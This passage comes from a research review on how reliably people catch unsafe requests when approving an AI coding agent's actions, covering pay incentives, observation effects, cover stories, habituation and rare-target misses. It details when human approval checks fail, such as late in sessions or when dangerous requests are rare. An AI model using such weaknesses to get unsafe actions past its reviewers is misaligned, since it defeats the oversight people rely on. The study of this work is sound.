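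The table shows what this participant would do if half of the requests were unsafe and their discriminability were 1.5, the value used earlier.

| Payment | Most profitable behaviour | Catch rate | False denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Answer as fast as possible | Depends on which answer is quicker | Depends on which answer is quicker |
| Fee per completed task | Approve everything that keeps the agent going | 0% | 0% |
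| Bonus for correct denials only | Deny everything | 100% | 100% |
| Fine for misses only | Deny everything | 100% | 100% |
| Equal bonus for every correct answer | Use a neutral threshold | 77% | 23% |
| Fine for a miss four times the fine for a false denial | Deny on slight suspicion | 95% | 57% |

The effect of paying an equal bonus for every correct answer depends on the proportion of requests that are unsafe. If only one in a thousand is unsafe, a participant who approves everything without reading is right 99.9% of the time and earns almost the full bonus, though few people are this calculating.

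Researchers seldom explain their choices about pay. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with the help of AI. Participants received base pay in 83 of the studies and a bonus in 52, most often for accuracy. Researchers usually set the amounts by rule of thumb. They gave a purpose for the payments in 36 papers, mostly to make the experiment more realistic, but discussed how the incentives might have affected the results in only 12. Kaur and colleagues propose that researchers first decide which behaviour they want to encourage, then set the pay and document their reasons. In an approval study, that would mean stating how much a miss and a false denial each cost the participant. The 2026 agent studies that disclosed their pay used a fixed sum or an hourly rate, so neither mistake cost participants any money.

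A bonus doesn't reliably make people more careful. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated answers with and without AI assistance, and a bonus for correct ratings did not raise their overall accuracy. The bonus seemed to help on harder items, where the AI was wrong, but it did not reduce over-reliance, which means accepting the AI's wrong suggestions. Over-reliance is the closest equivalent to approving an unsafe request.

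*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) had more success with a bonus that varied from case to case and rewarded human judgement where it was likely to add most. The bonus reduced over-reliance and improved decisions, but it increased mental effort, and participants completed fewer tasks. An approval study could use the same scheme, but participants might then learn from the bonus which prompts to suspect.

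### Paying people to take a risk

*It's All About The Benjamins* (Christin, Egelman and colleagues, 2011) shows how strongly payment for completing a task can weaken caution. The researchers posted a job on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, that offered to pay people for "doing nothing". Workers had to download a program, run it on their own computer for an hour and send back the code it displayed. The instructions did not explain that the program ran a timer and reported some harmless information about the computer.

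Christin and colleagues reposted the job each week at higher pay. Of the people who viewed it, 22% ran the program for one cent, and about the same share did for five and ten cents. The share rose to 36% for 50 cents and 43% for a dollar. Half of the downloads requested administrator access, which made newer versions of Windows display an approval prompt. The prompt had no detectable effect on whether people ran the program.

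So the risk to their own computers did not make these workers cautious, at least when caution meant giving up the payment. About 70% of those who answered a later survey understood that running unknown programs was dangerous. But they may also have trusted the researchers, as Patrick suspected the bank customers did. They had been told in a consent form that this was research, and members of a workers' forum rated the job as legitimate because the money arrived on time and antivirus software gave no warning.

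Higher pay also changed who took part. Workers who received at least 50 cents rated such downloads as more dangerous than those who received less (2.9 versus 2.4 on a five-point scale), and more of them had an up-to-date version of Windows. Christin and colleagues conclude that higher pay attracted people who were more aware of the risk. Because each price ran in a different week and workers chose whether to accept, their data cannot separate how money affected a given person's behavior from how it affected who accepted. An approval study that raises its fee faces the same problem, because it may attract more security-conscious participants while giving them a stronger reason to finish the task.

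Higher pay made participants more diligent. The share of submitted codes that were fake fell from 47% at one cent to 15% at a dollar, and more people ran the program for the full hour. If a researcher pays for finished work, being diligent includes completing the risky step.

### Fining people for a wrong Yes

Busse and colleagues instead used money to represent the damage from ignoring a warning. They analysed data from 1,236 Mechanical Turk workers who clicked through a series of dialogs, each naming the signer of a message. Workers were told to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse all others. In two of the three payment groups, each correct acceptance added 2.5 or 10 cents to a bonus of up to 50 cents, and accepting a message from an unknown signer lost them the whole bonus. The third group had no bonus.

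The smaller bonus increment lowered the share of choices that broke the instructions by 12 percentage points (uncertainty range 7 to 18), and the larger one by 14 (9 to 20). These ranges overlap so much that the regression gives little support to Busse and colleagues' suggestion that the larger increment worked better. Anyone who read the signer's name could tell the messages apart, so the improvement probably came mostly from attention. Of the participants who answered a question about it, 87% said the bonus had made them read more carefully.

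However, the penalty for a mistake depends on how much the participant has already earned. A participant who has earned nothing loses nothing by accepting a bad message. One with 50 cents risks all of it and cannot gain anything by accepting a good message, so refusing everything is most profitable. Between these extremes, a wrong acceptance costs up to 19 times as much as a wrong refusal with the smaller increment, but only up to four times as much with the larger one. The larger increment also lets participants rebuild a lost bonus in five clicks. Paying more per click therefore makes a wrong acceptance less serious relative to a wrong refusal, which may be one reason the higher amount had so little additional effect.

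Busse and colleagues also excluded 60 people who had refused every message. Excluding them is reasonable if they were ignoring the instructions, but it removes the participants with the lowest thresholds for refusing. In an approval study, the same rule would lower both the catch rate and the false denial rate.

### Ways to give participants something to lose

When participants use their own accounts or projects, any loss is their own. They also know the material, which changes how well they can judge a request, so higher stakes would not be the only cause of a higher catch rate. Participants still trust the researchers, however. The fees in the bank study were only about $1,700, but the researchers needed approval from ethics boards at two universities and software that made a secure connection look insecure without recording anyone's password. They also lost 21 of the 88 people who came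 forward, 11 because they did not know or had never used the bank's picture feature.

Their ethical rule was to deceive participants only into believing they were less safe than they really were, and it would carry over well to agent studies. Researchers could plant a request in a participant's own project that looks destructive but does nothing. But the agent could also make a real mistake, so they would have to back up the project first. Telling participants about the backup would remove much of the stake, while hiding it would be another deception to justify to the ethics board. Recruitment would probably favour people with hobby or open-source projects, because many employers would not let a researcher watch an agent work on their code.

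Researchers can also give participants money at the start and deduct from it for mistakes. This puts a known price on each kind of error and works with any task, but it tells participants what to look for. Participants who have read that each dangerous command they approve costs $2 will look for dangerous commands, when a developer at work would be trying to finish a feature. Researchers can avoid this by paying for the state of the project at the end, with deductions for missing files or leaked data as well as for unfinished work. Participants would then have to work out for themselves that some approvals could cost them money.

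An endowment of $20 for each of 500 participants would cost up to $10,000. Ethics boards may also worry about unequal pay. Busse and colleagues tried to avoid this by offering everyone the full bonus afterwards, whatever they had lost, but this required deception. It also failed in practice because only 12% of participants collected the bonus, which was paid through a separate task.

Researchers often combine money with a fictional scenario, which makes the effect of either hard to isolate. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) compared two groups of participants who were diagnosing a disease. One group was told the disease was mild and began to lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other was told it was life-threatening and began to lose a £4.50 bonus below 90%. A difference between the groups could come from the bonus amount, the accuracy target or the description of the disease.

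A third possibility is to have participants do work they will keep, such as building their own website or sorting their family photos. Mistakes then matter to them, and they also have a reason to approve the agent's actions because they want the result. The endowment doesn't give them that reason unless it also pays for progress. Patrick's proposed redesign of the bank study partly does this, because participants would prepare an investment plan and log in to their bank only to look up their assets. He recommended one suspicious login per session to keep the study's purpose hidden, which means recruiting more people.

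Because participants' work differs, researchers would have to agree with each of them on what counts as an unsafe request, without revealing why. A deleted photo folder, for example, may be irreplaceable for one person and clutter for another. The stakes also grow during the session, since participants have little to lose in the first few minutes. The sample would be limited to people with a suitable project and several free hours, who may not resemble those who approve an agent's actions for a living.

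### Who pays for a lost database

A small bonus poorly reproduces the stakes of protecting a production database, the live data a business runs on. Suppose approving an action that destroys the database (a miss) costs a company $50,000, while rejecting a safe action (a false denial) wastes two minutes of a developer's time, worth $2. The miss costs 25,000 times as much. A study that deducts 2.5 cents for a false denial would have to deduct $625 for a miss to keep the same ratio. Few participants could accept such a fine, and researchers would struggle to collect it. A participant who loses a bonus also ends up no poorer than before the study and does not have to explain the loss to colleagues or customers.

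Even the right ratio would not make participants read the right amount. For a participant who values their time at $10 an hour, a 50-cent loss on one request in a thousand justifies less than a fifth of a second of reading per prompt. If 40% of requests are unsafe, the same loss justifies over a minute. Small bonuses can make reading worthwhile in a laboratory study, but largely because unsafe requests are so common there. Busse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows which sums correspond to which real losses.

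The company loses the $50,000, though, and the person who pressed Yes may bear little of that loss. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that ignoring security advice is often rational for a similar reason. He estimated that learning to recognise fraudulent web addresses saves the average user less than a dollar a year in direct losses. At $15 an hour, that would justify about four minutes of effort a year.

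The same reasoning applies to an employee who approves an agent's actions. Suppose an approver with a discriminability of 1.5 faces one unsafe request in a thousand, a miss destroys ten hours of their own work, and a false denial wastes two minutes. With the best threshold, they catch 48% of unsafe requests, and checking saves them about ten seconds per prompt on average, before subtracting reading time. If the employer bears nine tenths of the loss from a miss but the employee still bears the whole delay, the best threshold for the employee catches only 6% of unsafe requests. Checking then saves them less than a tenth of a second per prompt, so an employee who considered only their own time would stop reading the prompts.

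Most employees have other reasons to be careful, such as loyalty to colleagues or fear of blame. The strength of these motives probably varies between workplaces, especially with whether anyone can trace an incident to the person who approved the action. But a study that gives participants a large personal stake could overestimate how carefully employees check an agent's actions, even if it describes freelancers working on their own projects rather well. Researchers therefore need to know how much of the loss would fall on the approvers they want to describe before they decide how much participants can lose in the laboratory.

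## Knowing that one is being studied

Even participants with a realistic amount to lose know that a researcher will look at their answers. This can affect approvals in three ways that people often treat as one. A participant who knows the session is being recorded may read prompts they would normally skip. One who knows the study is about safety may look for dangerous commands and deny anything slightly odd. One who wants to help the researcher may approve whatever keeps the agent going, because a denial could leave the task unfinished.

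The first two influences tend to raise the catch rate, and the third can lower it. The table applies the signal detection model to one approver with a discriminability of 1.5, and each row adds one influence to the row above. The reading rates and thresholds are illustrative.

| | Prompts read | Threshold | Catch rate | False denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works unobserved | 50% | 1.5 | 25% | 3% |
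| Knows someone is watching | 80% | 1.5 | 40% | 5% |
| Also knows the study is about safety | 80% | 1.0 | 55% | 13% |
| Also wants to help finish the task | 80% | 2.0 | 25% | 2% |

The approver catches a quarter of the unsafe requests in both the first and last rows, although all three influences are present in the last. The study would overstate the catch rate if the wish to help were slightly weaker and understate it if the wish were slightly stronger. Researchers can't work out the net direction by reasoning alone, so they have to measure it.

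### Good subjects and the Hawthorne effect

*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) opens with a 1908 complaint about participants' "cheerful willingness to assist the investigator". Orne proposed that participants look for clues to the researcher's hypothesis, which he called demand characteristics, and then behave as a good subject would.

In an approval study, it isn't obvious what a good subject would do. A good subject gets the website built if the instructions emphasize that task, or catches the attack if they emphasize security. Participants can also pick up clues from the recruitment advert, a questionnaire before the task, or the prompt itself.

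The problem is also called the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone factory near Chicago where productivity rose between 1924 and 1933 among workers whom managers supervised closely as part of a research programme. In *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014) found 19 studies designed to test whether taking part in research changes behaviour, all but one from the health sciences. Twelve found at least some statistically significant evidence that it does. McCambridge and colleagues saw no single effect across such varied studies, and concluded that the size, causes and conditions of such effects remain uncertain. McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014) then proposed the broader term in their title, *Research participation effects*, for the whole family of biases.

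The most relevant figure in the review comes from eight studies of people who were observed or knew they were being studied. Their combined odds ratio was 1.21 (uncertainty range 1.03 to 1.41), meaning that the odds of the behaviour (the share of people who do it divided by the share who don't) were 21% higher. If observation had the same effect on Anthropic's testers, their catch rate of 13.6% would correspond to 11.5% without observation. Even an effect at the top of the range would only bring it down to 10%.

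The true effect may be smaller still. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, found an overall odds ratio of 1.41, but nearly all of the effect came from the seven weaker studies, which gave 1.79. The eight better studies gave 1.04, which is hard to distinguish from no effect. However, these studies measured things like alcohol consumption and antibiotic prescriptions, whereas approving a command is a much quicker decision that the same person repeats many times. Evidence on demand characteristics outside the laboratory is also thin. The review *The effects of demand characteristics on research participant behaviours in non-laboratory settings* found only seven eligible studies, one of them an experiment.

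### Stating the desired answer on purpose

Most researchers try to hide what they hope to find. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) instead told participants what behaviour they expected or wanted, to measure how much this affects the results. About 19,000 people took part in seven online experiments built around eleven standard economics tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing, or pressing keys for pay. In the weak version of the signal, some participants read that the researchers expected people with these instructions to give, invest or work more than they normally would, while others read that the researchers expected less. In the strong version, participants read that they would be doing the researchers a favour by giving, investing or working more, or less, than usual.

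The gap between the "more" and "less" groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations with the weak signal and ranged from almost nothing to 0.29, depending on the task. With the strong signal, it averaged about 0.6 and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06. If half of participants deny a single yes-or-no request, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so the average gaps would be 6 or 7 points with the weak signal and about 30 points with the strong one.

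De Quidt and colleagues treat the two groups as bounds. A typical study gives only faint hints about what the researcher wants, so an explicit statement should influence participants more than the hints do. If it does, the behaviour of people who are not influenced at all lies somewhere between that of the two groups. Researchers cannot check this assumption directly, because they cannot observe how participants would behave without any hints.

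The method also works only if most people go along with the researcher, and most do. In one experiment, people made a choice without any signal of what the researcher wanted, then again with a strong one. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change their answer and 5% moved in the opposite direction. In the key-pressing task, pleasing the researcher motivated people about as much as a 20% rise in pay.

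Other work also mostly finds a modest average effect. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 results from 52 studies and found an average shift of 0.21 standard deviations towards the stated hypothesis, though the size varied between studies. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) tested 2,254 people from Prolific. Participants who were told the hypothesis had different beliefs about the study's purpose, but showed no sign of behaving differently. None of this research involved approving an agent's actions, so the figures are only benchmarks.

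### A version for approvals

An approval study could copy the method by adding one sentence to the end of its instructions. One group would read:

> We expect participants who read these instructions to deny more of the agent's requests than they normally would.

A second group would read:

> We expect participants who read these instructions to deny fewer of the agent's requests than they normally would.

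A third group would read neither sentence. The first two groups are told different things, but both sentences are true because the researchers do expect each one to shift behaviour in the direction it states. De Quidt and colleagues chose their wording for the same reason. The sentences refer to requests in general, since mentioning dangerous requests would reveal that there are some.

Suppose the "deny more" group catches 52% of unsafe requests and denies 12% of acceptable ones, while the "deny fewer" group catches 43% and denies 8%. Discriminability is about 1.2 in both groups, so the sentences changed people's threshold for denying a request but not their ability to tell unsafe requests from acceptable ones. If the bounding assumption holds, the catch rate without any demand effect lies between 43% and 52%.

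The same approach works for comparing two prompt designs. Random assignment protects this comparison less than it seems to, because the design itself can hint at what the researchers want. A prompt that spells out a harmful consequence may suggest that they are hoping for a denial. This could explain part of the higher catch rate that Hossain and colleagues found with their consequence statement, since false denials rose too, but people may simply have become more cautious for good reason. If a second design had catch rates of 60% and 70% under the two sentences, its advantage over the first would be between 8 points (60 minus 52) and 27 points (70 minus 43).

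The bounds may not hold in an approval study, partly because either sentence tells participants that the researchers are interested in approvals, so both groups may read more carefully than they otherwise would. The bounds would then account for the pull towards yes or no but not for the extra attention. The third group provides a partial check. If its catch rate is below that of both other groups, the sentences have probably made people more alert.

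Second, a coding task may give participants a stronger reason to approve than a sentence about expectations gives them to deny, especially if one denial makes the task impossible to finish. De Quidt and colleagues discuss a similar problem in two older studies of sharing money, which critics suspected of giving participants strong hints. The effects in those studies were at least about as large as the effects of De Quidt and colleagues' own strong signal. An approval study in which one denial can make the task impossible to finish should therefore use the strong wording as well, and accept wider bounds.

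When each person sees only one planted request, the method needs about 930 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 6.5 points. De Quidt and colleagues got similar results by having the same people choose without a signal and then with one, which takes far fewer participants. An approval study could present the sentence late in the session, followed by a few new requests of similar difficulty. But by then people may be tired or may have realized that earlier requests were planted.

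### Priming people or keeping quiet

Researchers studying agents have made opposite choices about what to tell participants. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted participants to have privacy in mind. They began by asking 205 people recruited through Prolific how important privacy was to them and what worried them about it. This is priming, which means exposing participants to information that may influence how they behave later. Every permission question also included a warning that the agent or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data.

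Participants then decided what a fictional assistant could share. In a quarter of the 20 permission questions, the assistant asked for data it did not need. Wu and colleagues wanted the answers to reflect the care people might take when training a real assistant, but 97% of participants shared more than the task required at least once. Participants let the assistant share unnecessary data 78% of the time when they had wrongly judged it necessary, and 38% of the time when they had correctly judged it unnecessary.

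Priming should make people more cautious, so these misses are more convincing because people without a warning would probably have shared at least as much. Priming does not always work, though. In the bank study, the security instruction made role players no more careful. Priming also makes the refusals harder to interpret. Participants withheld their social security number in 46% of cases where the task needed it, but everyone had answered the opening questions, so there is no way to tell how much those questions contributed to this reluctance. The scenarios were also fictional, so participants may have been freer with data than they would be in real life.

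Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, did not tell their 22 participants that the study was about dark patterns. These are interface designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Participants joined hour-long Zoom sessions and were paid $25 an hour. They completed eight tasks themselves, using fictional personal details. In eight more, they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the work and could let it continue, which counted as approval, or skip ahead, which counted as disagreement.

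Participants avoided the pre-selected settings 33% of the time when working alone and 80% of the time when supervising the agent. They avoided 10 of the 16 dark patterns more often when supervising and two less often, and nobody fell for the other four in either condition. Each percentage is based on about 11 people, so the figures for individual patterns are very rough.

Participants probably soon realised what was being studied, however. After every task, they filled in a questionnaire about whether they had noticed dark patterns and how deceptive the design seemed, so from the second task onwards they had a good idea of what to look for. Tang and colleagues varied the order of tasks and conditions, which helps keep the comparison between working alone and supervising fair but cannot correct for a general rise in alertness. Only the first task in each session avoided this problem, leaving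 22 decisions across 16 dark patterns. As in Wu and colleagues' study, participants' failures are more trustworthy evidence than their successes, because people kept falling for some designs even after several questionnaires about dark patterns.

If the purpose had stayed hidden, the study could have estimated how people behave without a warning. A primed study estimates how they behave with the danger in mind. Neither condition fits every approver. Someone who finished security training this morning has more in common with the primed participants, while a hobbyist who installed a coding agent last night is closer to the unwarned ones. A researcher could measure the effect of the warning by randomly assigning people to the two briefings and giving everyone the same requests, but neither Wu and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues made that comparison.

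### Cover stories and their costs

Krol, Spring and colleagues, in USENIX's *Proceedings LASER 2016*, advise security researchers to avoid priming participants and describe ways of avoiding it that range from a vague description of the study to an outright lie. In one of their experiments, participants believed they were evaluating a tool that summarised academic papers, but the researchers were studying how they reacted to download warnings. A vague but true description, such as "a study of how people work with coding agents", is often enough for an approval study. The planted request still deceives participants, but they aren't also told a false story about what the researchers are studying.

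A researcher in the room can reveal the study's purpose through their manner. Krol and colleagues therefore recommend double-blind sessions where possible, in which the person running the session doesn't know the purpose either. They knew of only one earlier study in their field that had done this. Because this person can't ask useful follow-up questions or explain the study afterwards, a second researcher has to do so.

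Researchers who hide a study's real purpose from participants should debrief them afterward, revealing the purpose and explaining why it was secret. Some researchers also ask for consent again, now that participants know what they are agreeing to, and delete the data of anyone who refuses. This is fairer to participants, but it can distort the results. Suppose 40 of 200 participants deny a planted request, a catch rate of 20%. If 20 of the 160 who approved it withdraw their data out of embarrassment, the catch rate rises to 22%.

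Researchers usually ask participants an open question at the end, before the debriefing, about what the study was for. Excluding those who guessed correctly can lower the measured catch rate, because noticing the planted request may be how they found out. Suppose 40 of 200 participants deny the request, a catch rate of 20%, and 30 participants guess the purpose, including 20 who denied the request. Excluding all 30 removes half of the denials, leaving 20 among 170 people, and the catch rate falls to 12%.

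It is better to publish the catch rate with and without the participants who guessed the study's purpose, because the 2025 Prolific experiments suggest that people who guess the purpose don't necessarily act on it. Researchers can also ask participants which result they thought was wanted, as de Quidt and colleagues did. Participants who expected praise for denials would lean in the opposite direction from those who expected praise for finishing the task. *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, a review of two psychology journals, found that method sections very often did not mention checks for suspicion or how the researchers handled deception.

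The loss of trust caused by deception partly affects other researchers. Krol and colleagues cite a warning that deceived participants may distrust later studies, and note that economists tend to avoid deception altogether. People on sites like Prolific can take part in many studies, and someone who learns in a debriefing that one of the agent's commands was a trap will probably look for traps in the next study that involves an agent. Deception also undermines the bounding method, which only works if participants believe what researchers tell them about the results they expect. A field that relies heavily on cover stories could therefore lose its best tool for measuring demand effects.

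Even with a perfect cover story, participants know they are in a study. In the experiment with the summary tool, participants used their own laptops, which a bad download could have infected. Yet 29 of the 120 said they trusted the laboratory environment and assumed the researchers had checked the files.

A good cover story may even strengthen participants' wish to help. The more convinced they are that the researchers need their opinion of the summary tool, the more reason they have to click past a warning in the way. Hiding the purpose removes one influence that raises the catch rate but leaves the one that lowers it, so a well-concealed study can still make people look more careless than they are at work. Anthropic's testers knew about the evaluation but not its purpose, and for this reason alone their 13.6% catch rate could be too high or too low. The only way to remove all three influences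 is to observe people who do not know when they are being tested, and doing that at work raises questions of consent.

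## Short sessions and frequent unsafe requests

Short sessions remain a problem even when a study hides its purpose. According to Anthropic, developers using Claude Code are prompted to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions every day. Yan's participants made 18 decisions in a few minutes, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers made 12. Between a third and a half of the requests in these studies were unsafe, whereas nearly all requests at work are presumably harmless.

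People tend to catch fewer unsafe requests the longer they work and the more harmless prompts they see, so a short session with frequent unsafe requests should overstate the catch rate. The size of the overstatement depends on why people get worse, because only some of the causes disappear overnight.

### Four reasons a catch rate can fall

Tiredness reduces an approver's attention to everything, so after three hours of reviewing they pay less attention to prompts, error messages and email. Habituation weakens the response only to the kind of prompt that is repeated, so someone who barely glances at the sixtieth approval prompt may still read an unfamiliar error message carefully.

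Approvers learn to trust an agent through a run of good outcomes, for example after approving all 300 of its requests without anything breaking. When unsafe requests are rare, approvers also need stronger evidence before they deny a request.

| Cause | What it changes | After a night's rest | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Attention to everything on the screen | Catch rate recovers | Show an unfamiliar kind of message late in the session, which tired people will also read badly |
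| Habituation | Attention to one kind of prompt | Catch rate partly recovers | Change how the prompt looks, which should bring attention back |
| Learned trust | Belief that this agent is safe | Little or no recovery | Bring in a new agent, or let the old one make a visible mistake |
| Rarity | Threshold for denying, and how soon people stop looking | Little or no recovery | Change the share of unsafe requests but not the number of prompts |

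Learned trust is easy to confuse with the rarity of unsafe requests because a safe agent produces both. Researchers could separate them by giving two groups the same requests and varying what happens after a wrong approval. The project would visibly break in one group, while in the other nothing would seem to happen, as when a thief has not yet used a stolen password. Unsafe requests would be equally common in both groups, but only the second group would have reason to trust the agent more.

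### From 17% to 5% within a session

Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were apparently no harder to recognise, at least for software.

This steep drop could reflect which testers reached 50 prompts rather than a decline in vigilance. Anthropic does not say who they were, or whether it chose the position of the planted command at random. Someone who presses Yes without reading gets through more prompts in an hour than someone who studies each command, so the late group may have included more careless testers. Suppose careful testers catch 25% of planted commands and careless ones 3%, however long they have been working. If careful testers made up 64% of the early group and 10% of the late group, the catch rates would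 be 17% and 5% without anyone having become less careful.

Randomizing the position of the planted command would not fully solve the problem, because a tester due to see it at prompt 60 may finish at prompt 40. A better comparison would use only testers who got past 50 prompts, some of whom had seen the command near the start. If those early viewers caught 17% of the planted commands, testers do get worse as they go on, but if they caught 5%, they were careless from the beginning.

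The late group was also fairly small. Given the overall rate of 13.6%, it included at most about 28% of the testers, or 300 people, unless testers did better in mid-session than at the start.

Even if the decline is real, any of the four causes could have produced it. By prompt 50, a tester had been working for a while, had seen the same dialog dozens of times, had watched the agent do nothing wrong and had met no planted command. False denial rates would be of limited help in separating these causes. Suppose testers denied 3% of acceptable requests early on. That rate would fall to about 0.9% if they then stopped reading most prompts, or to about 0.5% if they kept reading but raised their threshold for denying a request. Distinguishing 0.9% from 0.5% would take several thousand prompts from each stage of the session.

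In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. So users do read some of what the agent shows them, which fits habituation to a frequent, familiar prompt better than general tiredness or blanket trust in the agent. But a plan also gives users more to disagree with, and changing it takes little effort.

Turan simulated what such a decline would mean for an agent's design. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of requests, the reviewer's capacity, then catches two percentage points fewer with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, the system is less safe when the reviewer sees every action, which lets 57% of the dangerous ones through, than when the reviewer sees 64% of actions, which lets 42% through. Turan acknowledges that this result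 follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that finding the true curve would require a study of real people. Anthropic's figures suggest a similar proportional fall, of about 70%, but from 17% instead of 100%.

### Growing less careful over months

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful about requests over time. The researchers think this is probably an underestimate, because people were describing their own behaviour. About a fifth (20.6%) said they approve by default.

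The survey figure doesn't separate the causes, but the interviews behind it contain hints of several. One developer described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, which sounds like habituation. Another reads every request and said this "really is exhausting". Two had become more willing to grant permissions as they gained experience with a particular agent or model. Trust in the tool or its vendor, from experience or reputation, made 57.0% of survey respondents more willing to approve requests. A participant in a 20-minute study may know the vendor's reputation but has had no time to gain experience with the agent being tested.

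Getting less careful is sometimes reasonable. A developer who has learned that an agent only asks to run the tests can spend less time on those requests. The survey had no question about whether people had also become worse at noticing the exceptions.

### Security warnings over five days and three weeks

The best evidence on how people respond to repeated prompts over days comes from studies of security warnings. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments, one on how attention changes and one on how people behave.

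In the first, 15 people each lay in a brain scanner at the same time of day for five days while a camera tracked their eyes. Every day they saw 260 images for three seconds each. Some were security warnings that always looked the same, and others were warnings that changed, for example by turning red or wobbling. The rest were pictures of ordinary software, including 20 new ones each day. The new pictures made it possible to separate habituation from tiredness, because tiredness should weaken responses to new images too.

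Attention to repeated warnings fell within each day and across the week. On average, people's eyes rested on 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but by the fifth day the brain scans no longer showed a significant recovery. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline.

In the second experiment, students used their own phones to install and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks. The apps came from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. The instructions listed four permissions, such as deleting photos or recording audio at any time, and told students never to install an app that requested one. Students had to pass a quiz on the list before starting, so they were very unlikely to be confused about what counted as unsafe.

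| | Refused risky apps at the start | Refused risky apps after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Warnings that changed appearance | 87% | 76% |
| All students | 87% | 64% |

Each student saw about five warnings per weekday, or roughly 70 in all. Some developers get at least that many from a coding agent in a day.

A break of a day or more before the warning helped here too, making the odds of refusing a risky app about 2.2 times as high, though this estimate is rough. But each warning a student saw lowered the odds by about 2.7%, and over three weeks this decline outweighed the benefit of breaks.

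Habituation was probably not the only cause. The researchers had checked that every app was safe, so students who installed a forbidden one suffered no harm and had reason to start trusting the store. Students may also have got bored with the study. But this was equally true of both groups, which differed only in how the warnings looked, so the 21-point gap between them at the end is good evidence of habituation. The 11 points that the changing-warning group lost could reflect trust, boredom, or habituation that a new look did not prevent.

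The 87% and 64% may both overestimate the rates among ordinary students. Of the 134 who began, 32 dropped out in the first seven days, and those who stayed were probably more conscientious. Risky permissions also appeared in 37% of the warnings, whereas an approver at work would see many repeated requests and few risky ones, so the experiment could not measure what happens when danger is rare.

An earlier report by members of the same team was more favourable to short studies. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) found that the pattern of habituation held across a five-day week and concluded that single-session studies are valid proxies for longer ones. This seems right for some questions, such as which of two prompt designs holds attention better, but not for estimating the refusal rate over a longer period. A single session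 on the first day of the app experiment would have put that rate near 87% for both kinds of warning.

Years of dismissing pop-ups may also have dulled a participant's response to the first approval prompt in a study. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and a brain-scan experiment on how habituation to everyday notifications carries over to security warnings people have never seen. The carry-over shrinks when a warning looks different from ordinary notifications or requires a different response. A laboratory prompt with an unusual design may therefore get more attention than the real product's prompt would, even in the first minute.

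### When the thing to find is rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search displays for a target and varied how often it appeared. People missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Other researchers have replicated this result many times.

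When targets are rare, people miss more of them, partly because they give up sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes how they inspect less of the display before answering that nothing is there. In an approval study, people would likewise spend less time on acceptable requests if unsafe ones were rare. Fleck and Mitroff proposed that the hand gets used to pressing the "absent" key. An approver with the same habit would press Yes before taking in the prompt, so being able to take back a Yes within a few seconds might prevent some misses.

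Searchers adjusted to rare targets, but less than the ideal observer in the signal detection model would. If misses and false alarms mattered equally, an ideal observer who missed 7% of targets at a base rate of 50% would miss about 53% at a base rate of 1%. The real searchers missed 30%. If only their threshold changed, it moved about three fifths as far as the ideal observer's would.

The frequency of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-security game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may have been harder to recognise for other reasons. Still, approvers who often deny file deletions may not catch the one request that changes who can read a database.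 A study with a realistic overall rate of unsafe requests could still overstate the catch rate by repeatedly planting the same kind of command.

Raising the stakes may only partly make up for rarity. According to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when rewards differed across targets than when they were equal. But when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect.

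### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether rarity has the same effect on experts doing their jobs. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at one hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

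| | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases called abnormal | 20% | 27% |

Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not.

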